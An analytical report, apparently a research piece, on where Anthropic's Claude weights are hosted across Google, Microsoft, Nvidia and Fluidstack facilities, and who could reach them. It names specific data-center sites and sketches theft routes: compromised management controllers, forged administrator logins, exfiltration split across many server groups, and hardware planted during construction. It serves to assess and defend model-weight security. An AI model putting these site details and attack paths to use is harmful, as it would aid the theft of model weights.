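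Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the first lease. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, borrows money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. The racks are going into data centers that Fluidstack, a company that builds and runs such sites, is leasing for Anthropic. According to Augment, the sites are reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

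At one of the sites, Anthropic pays Fluidstack for deployment and operating services as well as space. The S-1 also names a Fluidstack company as a provider of data-center operations, as Global Data Center Hub notes, and says the first facility of this kind began operating in 2026. We can infer that Claude's weights are in at least one of these buildings, although Anthropic hasn't announced which models run there.

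Less is known about the larger lease. The five sites will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, which is enough for the first lease but far too little for the larger one, which adds 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic will need more buildings, and companies that have never handled its weights may operate them. Under Anthropic Direct, the company's program for leasing chips and housing them in dedicated data centers, outside partners find the land and power and manage the sites, according to Forlini. Anthropic will therefore have more control over how it uses the chips, but it will still rely on other companies' technicians.

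### Why a rack's owner need not hold the weights

AI XPV Platform owns the racks, but it can't copy the weights unless its lease also lets its staff enter the building or log in to the machines. The insurers and banks that lent it money can't copy them either.

Broadcom's position could be different if its engineers repair the racks on site, because confidential computing does not fully protect against someone with physical access to a running server. Who does the maintenance, and under whose supervision, therefore matters more than who is named on the lease. The S-1's exhibits include a chip lease, but large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

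A default could also make it easier for the owner to reach the weights. If Anthropic stops paying under the first lease, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The TPUs' memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the attached servers may have disks that keep their data. Anthropic would have to wipe these disks, or destroy the keys to any encrypted data on them, before any rack left the building, and it would want to do so before a dispute turned hostile.

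This matters because a single rack could hold several complete copies of a model's weights. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a rack of 64 has about 12.3 terabytes. The hypothetical Claude model used earlier, with 2 trillion weights at one byte each, would fit on 11 chips.

Default looks unlikely while Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly, but if it did default, Anthropic could lose its financing and its chips at the same time. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". According to Reuters, some defaults would make a large part of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

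Google and Broadcom have one other route to the weights, through the products they supply. A flaw in the chip, its firmware or Google's TPU software would be present wherever the racks are installed, so leasing the TPUs doesn't remove this risk. Exploiting such a flaw would be harder than copying a file as the machine's administrator.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic by the time of the S-1 and committed another $20 billion, subject to performance targets. Bloomberg calculations published by Hindustan Times put Google's economic stake at 6.6% or more. The latest financing deal caps the stake at 14.99%, but Google can waive the cap.

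In November 2026, Google agreed to buy $10 billion of shares immediately after Anthropic's stock-market listing. Google is using an option from March, and the purchase is part of an investment it had already committed to make, according to Infobae's *Siete proveedores de Anthropic comprarán USD 26.000 millones de sus acciones* (2026). Broadcom will invest $1 billion at the same time, and both companies will receive non-voting shares, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*

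Google would lose money if someone stole Claude and damaged Anthropic's business, but it also develops Gemini, a direct competitor. The S-1 warns that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first and may "gain insight" into how Anthropic operates. They could do this without seeing the weights. For example, they could learn something about Anthropic's training schedule by measuring power use and seeing when thousands of chips become busy.

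### Whether TPUs train Claude or only serve it

Anthropic's postmortem showed that TPUs were serving Claude in August 2025. The evidence about training is less direct. Anthropic has repeatedly called Amazon its primary training partner, and its finance chief explained both TPU deals mainly in terms of customer demand. This could suggest that Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's hardware and uses Google's to serve it.

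But in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it trains and runs Claude on "a range of AI hardware", and named Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* also reports that the company uses a mix of the three for training and inference. Both statements could be true even if each type of chip were used only for training or only for inference, since Anthropic also says it matches workloads to the most suitable chips.

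Anthropic's documents for investors make such a strict division less likely. The S-1 describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". ANI's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026) reports that the roadshow presentation includes TPUs in a common pool that can go to research, model development or customers. The word "primary" also allows for a second training partner. TPUs are probably used both for training and for serving customers, in proportions that Anthropic doesn't disclose.

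If so, Google's data centers may hold models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. They may also hold checkpoints, which are easier to steal. A training site has to encrypt each new checkpoint itself.

### Claude on Google Cloud

Google also sells Claude to its own cloud customers, through the platform that Anthropic still called Vertex AI in April 2026. Anthropic's documentation describes this service, like Bedrock, as partner-operated, so Google must have working copies of the weights on machines that its own staff run, in addition to those on the TPUs that Anthropic rents.

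As on Bedrock, customers can choose between regional and global endpoints. In 2024 and 2025, Google's documentation listed regional endpoints for Claude in Columbus (Ohio), Belgium and, for some models, Singapore, so those regions must have held the weights of the models offered there. The list varied by model, so it doesn't show where Google keeps the newest versions of Claude.

Google's public promises about AI on its cloud mostly concern customers' data. For example, it promises not to train its models on customers' prompts without permission. Like AWS's promises about Bedrock, these promises don't clearly cover the weights. Google appears to have published nothing on partner models as specific as AWS's description of its deployment accounts. It is unknown how Anthropic delivers the weights, who holds the keys, and which Google employees could read the stored files.

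### What stands between Google's staff and the weights

Anthropic is the customer for the TPUs it rents directly, so Google's general safeguards for customer data should cover the weights on them. One of these safeguards, Binary Authorization for Borg, checks internal software before it runs. A program that can reach sensitive data must come from code that a second engineer has reviewed, which makes it difficult for a single dishonest employee to introduce a program that copies weights. Google Cloud also offers logs of its employees' access to customer content, which help customers discover improper access but don't prevent it.

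Confidential computing would protect the weights more strongly. In 2025, Google sold confidential virtual machines to cloud customers, but these relied on security features in AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips. For accelerators without such features, Pattern Labs and Anthropic could offer only a weaker workaround.

Google has built a stronger system for its own use. Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs for features on phones. Google says the system shields users' data even from Google. This is good evidence that TPUs can run inside a sealed environment, but it doesn't show that Claude runs in one, and neither company appears to have announced that it does.

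Leasing the racks keeps Google's cloud administrators out, but Anthropic also goes without the internal checks Google has spent many years developing. Anthropic and the site's operator have to provide the equivalent themselves, and whether the weights are safer at a leased site depends on how well they do it. Anthropic could design the whole system around protecting its models, which would be an advantage over a general-purpose cloud. But a new data center with newly hired technicians is also a tempting target for attackers.

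### The theft of Google's TPU secrets

Google's safeguards have failed to stop an insider at least once. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, worked on software for its AI data centers. His case concerned the machines that now run Claude, but not Claude itself or the weights of any other model.

According to US prosecutors, Ding began copying confidential Google files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This got around controls that might have caught him sending out the original files. He took more than two thousand pages, covering the design of TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card Google had developed for its data centers.

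While employed at Google, Ding also worked with technology companies in China and founded one himself. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States to make it look as if he was at work there when he was in China.

Google questioned him in December 2023 about a more recent upload. He said he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Google searched its own network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads more than a year and a half after they began.

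The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

A thief couldn't copy Claude's weights the way Ding copied two thousand pages of text, by pasting them into a notes application. Two terabytes of weights are far larger than that text, so a transfer would be much easier to notice or block. Fewer people should also have permission to read the weights, whereas Ding already had legitimate access to much of what he took.

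But his case shows the risk of relying on detection. Google is among the most capable security organizations in the world, and the stolen material was among its most valuable, yet only a clue from an investor event exposed him. His conviction, four years after the first upload, may deter other insiders, but it can't undo the theft. The stolen files could also help someone look for weaknesses in the TPU systems, although there is no public evidence that anyone has used them against Claude.

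## Microsoft and Nvidia: from selling Claude to hosting it

Microsoft began selling Claude to its cloud customers in November 2025, but copies of Claude running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, were not announced until the end of June 2026. In the seven months between, a company could buy Claude from Microsoft and send requests to a Microsoft address, while Anthropic answered them from machines outside Azure.

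Nvidia designed the chips that run Claude on Azure. It has also invested in Anthropic and helps its engineers make Claude run faster, but none of this requires Nvidia to have the weights.

### The agreement of November 2025

The three companies announced their partnership on 18 November 2025. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity, using Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems (Anthropic, 2025). It is unclear from the announcement whether the $30 billion pays for any of that gigawatt. Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, a combined maximum equal to half of Anthropic's Azure commitment.

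The commitment to Microsoft has grown since then. In the confidential draft of the S-1, it was $31.4 billion, payable between November 2026 and May 2033, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The cancellation terms were the same as Google's. The 26 October public filing raised the minimum to $44.9 billion, and the 10 November version gave a range of $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion, as TNOnline reported.

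If the dates haven't changed, Anthropic will pay Microsoft around $7.4 billion a year, about two-thirds of its annual minimum at Amazon and less than half of its minimum at Google. Anthropic's commitments of all kinds came to $895.4 billion in early November, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд*, so Microsoft's share was about 5%.

Azure was already running Claude for customers several months before the first date in the payment schedule, so the schedule is a poor guide to when the weights arrived.

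### In the catalog but not on Azure

Microsoft Foundry is an Azure service that offers AI models from many developers. Its first Claude models were Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, and by December 2025 it also offered Opus 4.5. According to Microsoft's documentation from that month, customers had to create a project in one of two Azure regions, East US 2 or Sweden Central, to use any of these models.

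The regions on that list, in Virginia and Sweden, showed only where a customer's project was set up, not where Claude's weights were held. In April 2026, Microsoft said in its data-privacy documentation that it managed the API endpoint, while Anthropic hosted and managed the model. Prompts and answers could be processed anywhere in the world.

The same month, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum when Claude would run on Azure machines in Europe (Sondre, 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). Karnam Venkata Rajeswari, a moderator from Microsoft's external staff, confirmed that Claude ran on infrastructure managed by Anthropic, even for customers who had chosen Sweden.

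These statements date from five months after the launch, but the arrangement was almost certainly the same from the start. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says the option it now calls "hosted on Anthropic" is the former Foundry Preview. Microsoft's documentation from June 2026, just before general availability, still listed every Claude model in Foundry as a preview.

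During the preview, Microsoft therefore acted much like the reseller that forwards a bank's requests to Anthropic. It checked the customer's identity, counted the usage and sent the bill, none of which required the weights.

"Anthropic-managed" means that Anthropic ran the machines, but it doesn't specify where they were. Anthropic owned very few data centers, so the machines must usually have been in another company's building. Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest known hosts at the time, and their chips probably processed some of the requests that customers sent to Microsoft.

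### Claude arrives on Azure

Claude became generally available in Foundry, "hosted on Azure", at the end of June 2026. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported the launch on 30 June. The first two models were Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, and Sonnet 5 followed within days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft stated that Azure processed the requests, so this is the first documented case of Claude's weights on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic may have used Azure for research or training before then, but neither company has announced such use.

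Nvidia's *Claude Meets Blackwell Ultra* confirms that the models run on GB300 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 GPUs with roughly 20 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The hypothetical 2-terabyte Claude model used earlier would fit on eight of these GPUs, so a rack could hold nine copies. That would leave little memory for customers' requests, so four or five copies is more realistic.

Anthropic kept the older arrangement as a second option. A customer now chooses between the two when setting up a model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* listed the following choices in late November 2026:

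| | Hosted on Azure | Hosted on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the service | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Machines | Azure | Not public |
| Models | Opus 5.5, 5 and 4.8; Sonnet 5.5 and 5; Haiku 5.5 and 4.5 | All 18 Claude models in Foundry |
| Routing | Global, or United States only | Global |
| Are the weights on Azure? | Yes (documented) | Unknown |

Eleven of the 18 models are available only in the right-hand column. They include older models, such as Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and every version of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Microsoft announced that Fable 5 was "available today in Microsoft Foundry", but Anthropic's list gives no Azure-hosted version of it, so Microsoft was announcing that it would sell the model, not host it.

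Amazon, by contrast, runs both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on Bedrock. Anthropic hasn't explained why Azure doesn't. It says it wants the two Foundry options to offer the same models eventually, so the gap could come from a shortage of chips or unfinished engineering work. Anthropic could also be wary of putting its most valuable weights with another host, but there is no direct evidence for this.

### Where the Azure copies are

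Customers can restrict an Azure-hosted model to the United States by using what Microsoft calls a US data zone. At least one Azure region in the country must therefore hold the weights of each model offered this way, but Microsoft doesn't say which region.

The evidence for Europe is much weaker. InfoQ quotes a user who found Azure-hosted Claude listed under Sweden, but with global routing, which lets requests run in another country. There was no European data zone in July 2026, and Anthropic's documentation still listed only the American one in November, although Anthropic had earlier given 2026 as its target for a European one. Until it opens, we can't tell whether an Azure data center in Sweden holds a copy of Claude.

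Azure also seems to have had few machines for Claude in the first weeks. Two users quoted by InfoQ complained that they had to apply for capacity through a form and hope Microsoft approved it.

Microsoft rents some of its Nvidia capacity from smaller companies, so an Azure machine may be in a building that Microsoft doesn't own. In November 2025, for example, it agreed to rent GB300 systems from IREN, a data-center company, at a site in Texas. Nobody has said that Claude runs there. If it did, IREN's technicians could reach the racks, and IREN would be a custodian of the weights without having a contract with Anthropic.

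### Who runs Claude on Azure

AWS's own team runs the machines that serve Claude on Bedrock, and Anthropic's staff can't log in to them. On Azure, Anthropic runs the service. Microsoft supplies the chips, the building and the cloud software, and Anthropic loads the model, which makes Microsoft's role closer to Google's role with the TPUs that Anthropic rents.

Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure itself, as InfoQ points out, which makes them easier for cautious European companies to approve. Claude, by contrast, remains a marketplace product, which Microsoft classes among "Non-Microsoft Products".

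This arrangement has disadvantages for some customers, but it is probably better for the security of the weights. Anthropic can watch its own machines for signs of an intruder, choose the software that loads the model and decide when to delete a copy. It doesn't have to hand a finished model to another company's engineers. Microsoft is still a custodian because its staff control the premises and the layer of software beneath Anthropic's. Neither company has said who holds the decryption keys.

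### Claude inside Copilot

Microsoft also uses Claude in Copilot, its family of AI assistants. It had added Claude to Copilot's Researcher tool and Copilot Studio by autumn 2025, and in the November agreement it committed to keeping Claude in those products and in GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers.

In documentation from that autumn, quoted in *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants*, Microsoft warned customers that Claude processed their data outside Microsoft-managed environments. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub in 2025 named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Anthropic as the hosts of the Claude models in GitHub Copilot, so Microsoft was selling a programming assistant that sent requests to its two largest cloud competitors.

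In January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a "subprocessor" for Copilot, meaning a supplier that handles customer data under Microsoft's contract. This changed the legal responsibility for the prompts but not where Claude ran. Since June, Microsoft could have switched some Copilot requests to Claude on Azure, though neither company appears to have announced such a switch. We don't know where Claude runs when Copilot uses it today.

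### What keeps Microsoft's staff out

Azure's engineers have no standing access to customers' data and must request temporary permission for a particular task. Customers who use an optional feature called Customer Lockbox can approve or refuse some of these requests. Microsoft's software enforces these rules, so a sufficiently privileged insider, or an intruder with that insider's login, might find a way around them.

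Confidential computing offers stronger protection, and Azure has sold it for Nvidia GPUs since 2024. A customer rents a virtual machine whose AMD processor encrypts the machine's memory. The attached Nvidia H100 blocks outside access to its memory, and the two chips encrypt data traveling between them. A key server can check signed reports from both chips before releasing a key.

That first version had a single H100 GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 22 such GPUs, so the product was far too small for a large Claude model, regardless of how secure it was.

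Claude's machines on Azure are much bigger, but they may lack equivalent protection. In January 2026, Nvidia described its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across the processors, the GPUs and the links between them. The GB300 NVL72 is the previous generation, so if Nvidia's description is right, Anthropic can't protect a whole GB300 rack this way, although it can still encrypt stored data and restrict who logs in.

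Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft also covers Vera Rubin systems, so newer Azure machines could protect the weights better. Anthropic would still have to switch the feature on, build its loading software around it, and decide whom to trust with the checks. Azure provides both an attestation service and a key service, but if Anthropic used both, Microsoft would decide whether its own machine was safe enough to receive the key. Anthropic could avoid this by using a key server outside Azure.

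Even a well-designed system can be vulnerable to a technician who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its main board, and recorded the encrypted traffic. From this they extracted the keys Intel processors use for attestation, which also let them undermine the checks on attached Nvidia GPUs. On AMD processors, they recovered keys used by software inside the protected virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key. The attack needs physical access, which most hackers don't have but data-center staff do. It hasn't been demonstrated on the GB300, which uses Nvidia's own processor and a different kind of memory.

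### What the companies say about the weights

Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia appears to have said publicly that any of these features protects Claude's weights. Their June launch posts covered other kinds of security. Microsoft described how customers could control their employees' access to Claude and prevent Anthropic from retaining their prompts. Nvidia recommended a design for limiting what a Claude agent could do on a company's network.

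Elsewhere, Microsoft explains that AI models in Foundry run inside Azure virtual machines under a "zero-trust" architecture. Here, "zero-trust" means that Microsoft doesn't assume the models are safe. If somebody had hidden malware in a model, the virtual machine should stop it from attacking Azure. The virtual machine does little to stop an attacker who already controls Azure from reaching the model.

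Microsoft also promises "full Azure data residency" for the Azure-hosted version of Opus 5. Like Amazon's and Google's promises, this covers the processing of customers' requests. It doesn't cover who can open the file containing the weights.

The lack of a public promise isn't evidence of poor protection, because Anthropic's contract with Microsoft may set detailed rules, and companies often keep such rules secret. But outsiders have less information here than they do about Bedrock, where AWS has published a description of the system.

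### What Nvidia receives

Nvidia and Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to work together on design and engineering. According to Nvidia's copy of the announcement, the aim is partly to make Claude run better on Nvidia's chips and partly to adapt future chips to Claude. This work might seem to require giving Nvidia the model.

Most of the work of tuning Claude for Nvidia's chips doesn't require Claude's weights. The time a chip takes to multiply two tables of numbers depends mainly on the size of the tables and hardly at all on the numbers in them, so Nvidia's engineers can measure the chip's speed with random numbers in tables of the right size. Anthropic did something similar when it sent the developers of the TPU compiler a short program that reproduced a fault.

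Some tasks need the real weights. For example, storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory but can make the answers worse, and testing how much worse requires the real weights. Anthropic can run that test on its own machines and send Nvidia only the results.

Nothing public shows that Nvidia has received Claude's weights. Nvidia may well have learned the sizes of the model's layers and how Anthropic divides the model among chips. This information is commercially valuable and could help a rival, but it isn't enough to run Claude.

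Nvidia is also a customer. In Microsoft's post, Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano says the company's engineers use Claude agents in their daily work. Like other customers, they send prompts and receive answers. Nvidia is also an investor, for which it receives shares. It and Microsoft were among the seven suppliers that committed $26 billion to Anthropic around its stock-market listing in November 2026.

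As with Google's TPUs, the more realistic danger is a flaw in something Nvidia supplies. Its drivers and firmware run wherever Claude uses Nvidia GPUs, including at SpaceX and the smaller GPU clouds, so one serious vulnerability could expose several hosts at once. An attacker who stole the keys Nvidia uses to sign its firmware could do even more damage. Amazon's and Google's own chips would be unaffected, which is one security benefit of using several kinds of chip.

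### The Exchange Online break-in of 2023

Microsoft's security record matters more than usual because outsiders know little about its arrangements for Claude. The best account of a major failure is the Cyber Safety Review Board's April 2024 review of an intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The board was a US government panel that investigated large cyberattacks. The intrusion happened before Microsoft sold Claude and did not involve model weights.

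The attackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign tokens, which show that a user has logged in. The group could use the key to forge tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw, Exchange Online also accepted tokens signed with it for company and government accounts.

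In May and June 2023, the group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft. The key should have been retired in March 2021, but Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand after an outage and had no automatic system to do it. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the forged passes, using detailed logs it paid extra for. Microsoft then published a theory about how the key had been stolen, and took months to correct it after finding that the evidence was missing. By the time of the report, Microsoft still didn't know how the thieves had got the key. The Board called Microsoft's security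 culture "inadequate" and said it needed an overhaul.

In a similar attack on Azure, someone who forged a login could pose as an Anthropic administrator and have Claude's stored weights decrypted without breaking any encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic described such a scenario for Amazon's cloud. Tying the decryption keys to attestation would make this much harder.

### Microsoft's reforms since then

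Microsoft began its main reform program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, after the Board's report. The company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and told staff to put security ahead of new features. It also moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware that replaces them automatically, which addresses one of the failures in 2023.

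In April 2025, Microsoft reported that five of the program's 28 objectives were nearly complete and another 11 had made significant progress. It had also moved the service that signs consumer tokens onto confidential virtual machines. By November 2025, according to its next report, it had moved to confidential computing about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its login system for organizations. Microsoft evidently thinks the technology is good enough to protect its own most sensitive keys.

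These are Microsoft's assessments of its own work. The Board was the obvious body to check them, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

Two discoveries from 2025 suggest that the reforms were incomplete. In July, the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" entered the commands for them but often lacked the expertise to recognize a harmful one. Microsoft ended the practice for the department within days of the report. A company with weights on Azure therefore has reason to check who maintains the machines as well as who officially has access.

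The same month, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported a flaw in Entra ID that could have let him impersonate an administrator in almost any organization that used it. An old Microsoft interface failed to check which organization a certain kind of token came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. But the mistake was similar to the one in 2023, when Exchange Online accepted a token it should have refused. Foundry uses Entra ID to control access to Claude, and requires it for the Mythos models.

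## Fluidstack: data centers built for Anthropic

Anthropic hired Fluidstack in 2025 to build and operate data centers designed for Anthropic alone. The startup was still relatively unknown in the United States, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft had run data centers for years before hosting Claude. The work was so important to Fluidstack that it moved its headquarters from Britain to New York, according to Liberal.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

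### The $50 billion plan

Anthropic (2025) announced on 12 November that it would invest $50 billion in data centers with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. It expected sites to open throughout 2026. Anthropic said it picked Fluidstack for its "exceptional agility", meaning that it could deliver gigawatts of power quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described this as Anthropic's first major build-out undertaken directly rather than through a cloud company. Newser's *There's a New Player in Race to Set Up Our AI Infrastructure* (2025) noted that the announcement gave no precise locations.

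Several of the buildings come from companies that mine bitcoin. Mining uses a lot of electricity, so these companies already had the grid connections that AI data centers need, but they had trouble borrowing money to build. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, explain that chips are useful for four or five years, while a large data-center lease usually lasts 15 or more. Lenders therefore worried that a young tenant like Fluidstack would stop paying halfway through. Google removed this obstacle by promising to cover the rent if Fluidstack couldn't.

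Google had first explored placing its TPUs with better-known GPU clouds, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, but The Information reports that those talks made little progress. Many GPU clouds depend on Nvidia for chips and investment, which gives them a reason to avoid hardware from Nvidia's rivals.

### Which sites are Anthropic's

Only one Fluidstack site has a public, named link to Anthropic. The table also includes a site in Kentucky that Anthropic leases without Fluidstack.

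| Site | Building owner | Computing capacity | Is it for Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | Yes (documented) |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 360 MW | Probably (inferred) |
| Abernathy, Texas | A TeraWulf–Fluidstack joint venture, until TeraWulf left in 2026 | 168 MW | Probably (inferred) |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher Mining | At least 168 MW | Probably (inferred) |
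| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | 401 MW | Yes, under a direct lease |

The three inferred sites are the ones TeraWulf and Cipher have leased to Fluidstack, and the inference is based on Patel and colleagues naming those two companies as the suppliers of buildings for Anthropic's TPUs. The sites also fit what is known about the five Fluidstack sites, totaling 1.43 gigawatts, for Anthropic's first leased racks. The first four sites in the table total about 940 megawatts. If all four are among the five, the fifth is the one reportedly in Indiana and has up to 490 megawatts, but its address and owner are not public.

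According to the S-1, the first facility where Fluidstack provides operating services opened in 2026. It can't be River Bend, which isn't finished, so the weights are probably already at one of the sites in New York, Texas or Indiana.

River Bend is late. In November 2025, Hut 8's chief executive expected it to start operating in late 2026, according to TodayOnChain. The lease signed a month later moved the first data hall to the second quarter of 2027. Hut 8 already counted the site as under construction then, but didn't hold the official groundbreaking until 12 October 2026. At the ceremony, the chief executive said the company had nearly lost the project because it didn't yet have the power it needed, according to WWNO's *Hut 8 donated to Gov. Landry's PAC* (2026).

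Hut 8 has two other projects that are easy to confuse with this one. Its campus in Nueces County, Texas, is also for Anthropic, but through the cloud company Lambda and with Nvidia chips, according to BIC Magazine's *Anthropic reportedly signs $35B AI cloud deal tied to Texas data center*. On 1 December 2026, Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with an AI developer that it didn't name (Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*). No public evidence indicates that this developer is Anthropic.

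### The companies behind River Bend

River Bend is the best-documented site, partly because Hut 8, a listed company, had to explain the project to investors. There are at least six parties in the chain between the power line and Claude.

Entergy Louisiana supplies the electricity, initially 330 megawatts. Hut 8 is developing the campus, and one of its subsidiaries borrowed $3.25 billion for construction, according to TheEnergyMag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026). The law firm Milbank (2026) says the money pays for a "turnkey" data center and its substation. Hut 8 therefore has to deliver a finished building, not an empty shell. The engineering company Jacobs is designing, building and testing the data center with equipment from Vertiv, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

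Fluidstack has a 15-year, $7 billion lease on all 245 megawatts. Google guarantees the rent and related charges for the full term. A guarantor doesn't need to enter the building, but if Google ever had to pay, it might want to take over the lease or choose a new operator. Hut 8's announcement doesn't mention a right to do either.

The chips will be Google TPUs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is HUT Stock Rising Nearly 5% In Overnight Trading?*. The chips' owner will probably be AI XPV Platform, the financing company buying Anthropic's first leased racks. Another possible owner is a new company, also backed by banks and Blackstone, that will buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic from 2027 (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*).

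Anthropic, the last company in the chain, will almost certainly use the site. Hut 8 (2025) announced that it would deliver the capacity for Anthropic, using "high-performance clusters operated by Fluidstack". James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, welcomed the partnership in the same release.

A million TPUs need well over a gigawatt, so River Bend's 245 megawatts could power somewhat fewer than 245,000 of them. The site could hold more than 3,000 copies of the hypothetical 2-terabyte model used earlier, even if each copy took up a full rack of 64 TPUs to leave room for customers' requests.

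### Who can reach the machines

Owning the building and guaranteeing the rent matter less for the weights than the daily work on site. The public documents cover some of this work:

- **Entry.** Nobody has said who will employ the guards, issue the badges or keep the visitor log. It could be Hut 8, Fluidstack or a contractor.
- **Building maintenance.** In a separate release about the lease, Hut 8 (2025) said that it and Fluidstack expected to sign an agreement for "ongoing data center operations". If Hut 8's technicians look after the power and cooling under that agreement, they will work close to the racks and Hut 8 will be a custodian too.
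- **Work on the computers.** This is probably Fluidstack's job. Patel and colleagues report that it handles setup, cabling, testing and "remote hands" for Anthropic's TPUs. Remote hands are technicians who replace parts or move cables when an engineer elsewhere asks them to.
- **The network.** Fluidstack lays the cables, but it is not public who controls the switches, the firewall and the lines out of the building.
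- **Management software.** This isn't public either. Most data-center servers contain a small extra computer, the management controller, which can restart the server or replace its low-level software even when the main processor is off.

The management controllers may be the most important of these unknowns. Someone who controls them could start a server with altered software and wait for the weights to load. Attestation should stop this, but only if Anthropic requires it at these sites, and it hasn't said whether it does.

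Anthropic has written its own software to distribute work among its different kinds of chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic therefore probably decides which model runs on which rack, but we can't infer from this who administers the servers.

### Is a dedicated site safer than a shared cloud?

Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* calls the Fluidstack campuses "ring-fenced", but it is mainly describing capacity and cooling, not security. The term alone doesn't show that a data center dedicated to Anthropic is safer than a cloud shared with other customers.

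A dedicated site removes some routes to the weights. On a shared cloud, another customer might break out of a virtual machine or learn something from the timing of a shared processor, but a dedicated site has no other customers. Cloud companies' administrators also have no access, so a stolen Google or Amazon administrator's login would be of little use at River Bend.

Anthropic could also limit outgoing traffic more tightly, since nobody else needs the connection. Suppose a group of chips running one copy of Claude writes 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second across all its users. At about five bytes per token, that is 50 kilobytes per second. If the network capped the group's outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief would need about 463 days to send out 2 terabytes. The limit is weaker if the thief controls many groups at once, because each could send a different part of the file. A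 thousand groups would need about 11 hours, but they could not send answers to customers during that time, which Anthropic would notice quickly. Training sites are harder to protect this way because they may have to send large checkpoints to other places.

A new site is probably more vulnerable to a physical attack or a dishonest technician, at least in its first years. Anthropic and its partners have to supply their own equivalents of Amazon's Nitro System and Google's internal software checks. They also have to run background checks, escort visitors and destroy broken disks.

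They also have to do it with a new workforce. Fluidstack (2025) expected the $50 billion plan to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. Hut 8 expects at least 75 direct jobs at River Bend and about 1,000 workers at the peak of construction. Construction workers will never have access to a running copy of Claude, but one could hide a device in the building before the racks arrive.

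Dedicated sites are also easier to find. An attacker who gets into an ordinary AWS region still has to work out which racks hold Claude. At River Bend, the location, landlord, engineering company and expected opening date are public, and the attacker can assume that almost every rack is worth stealing from.

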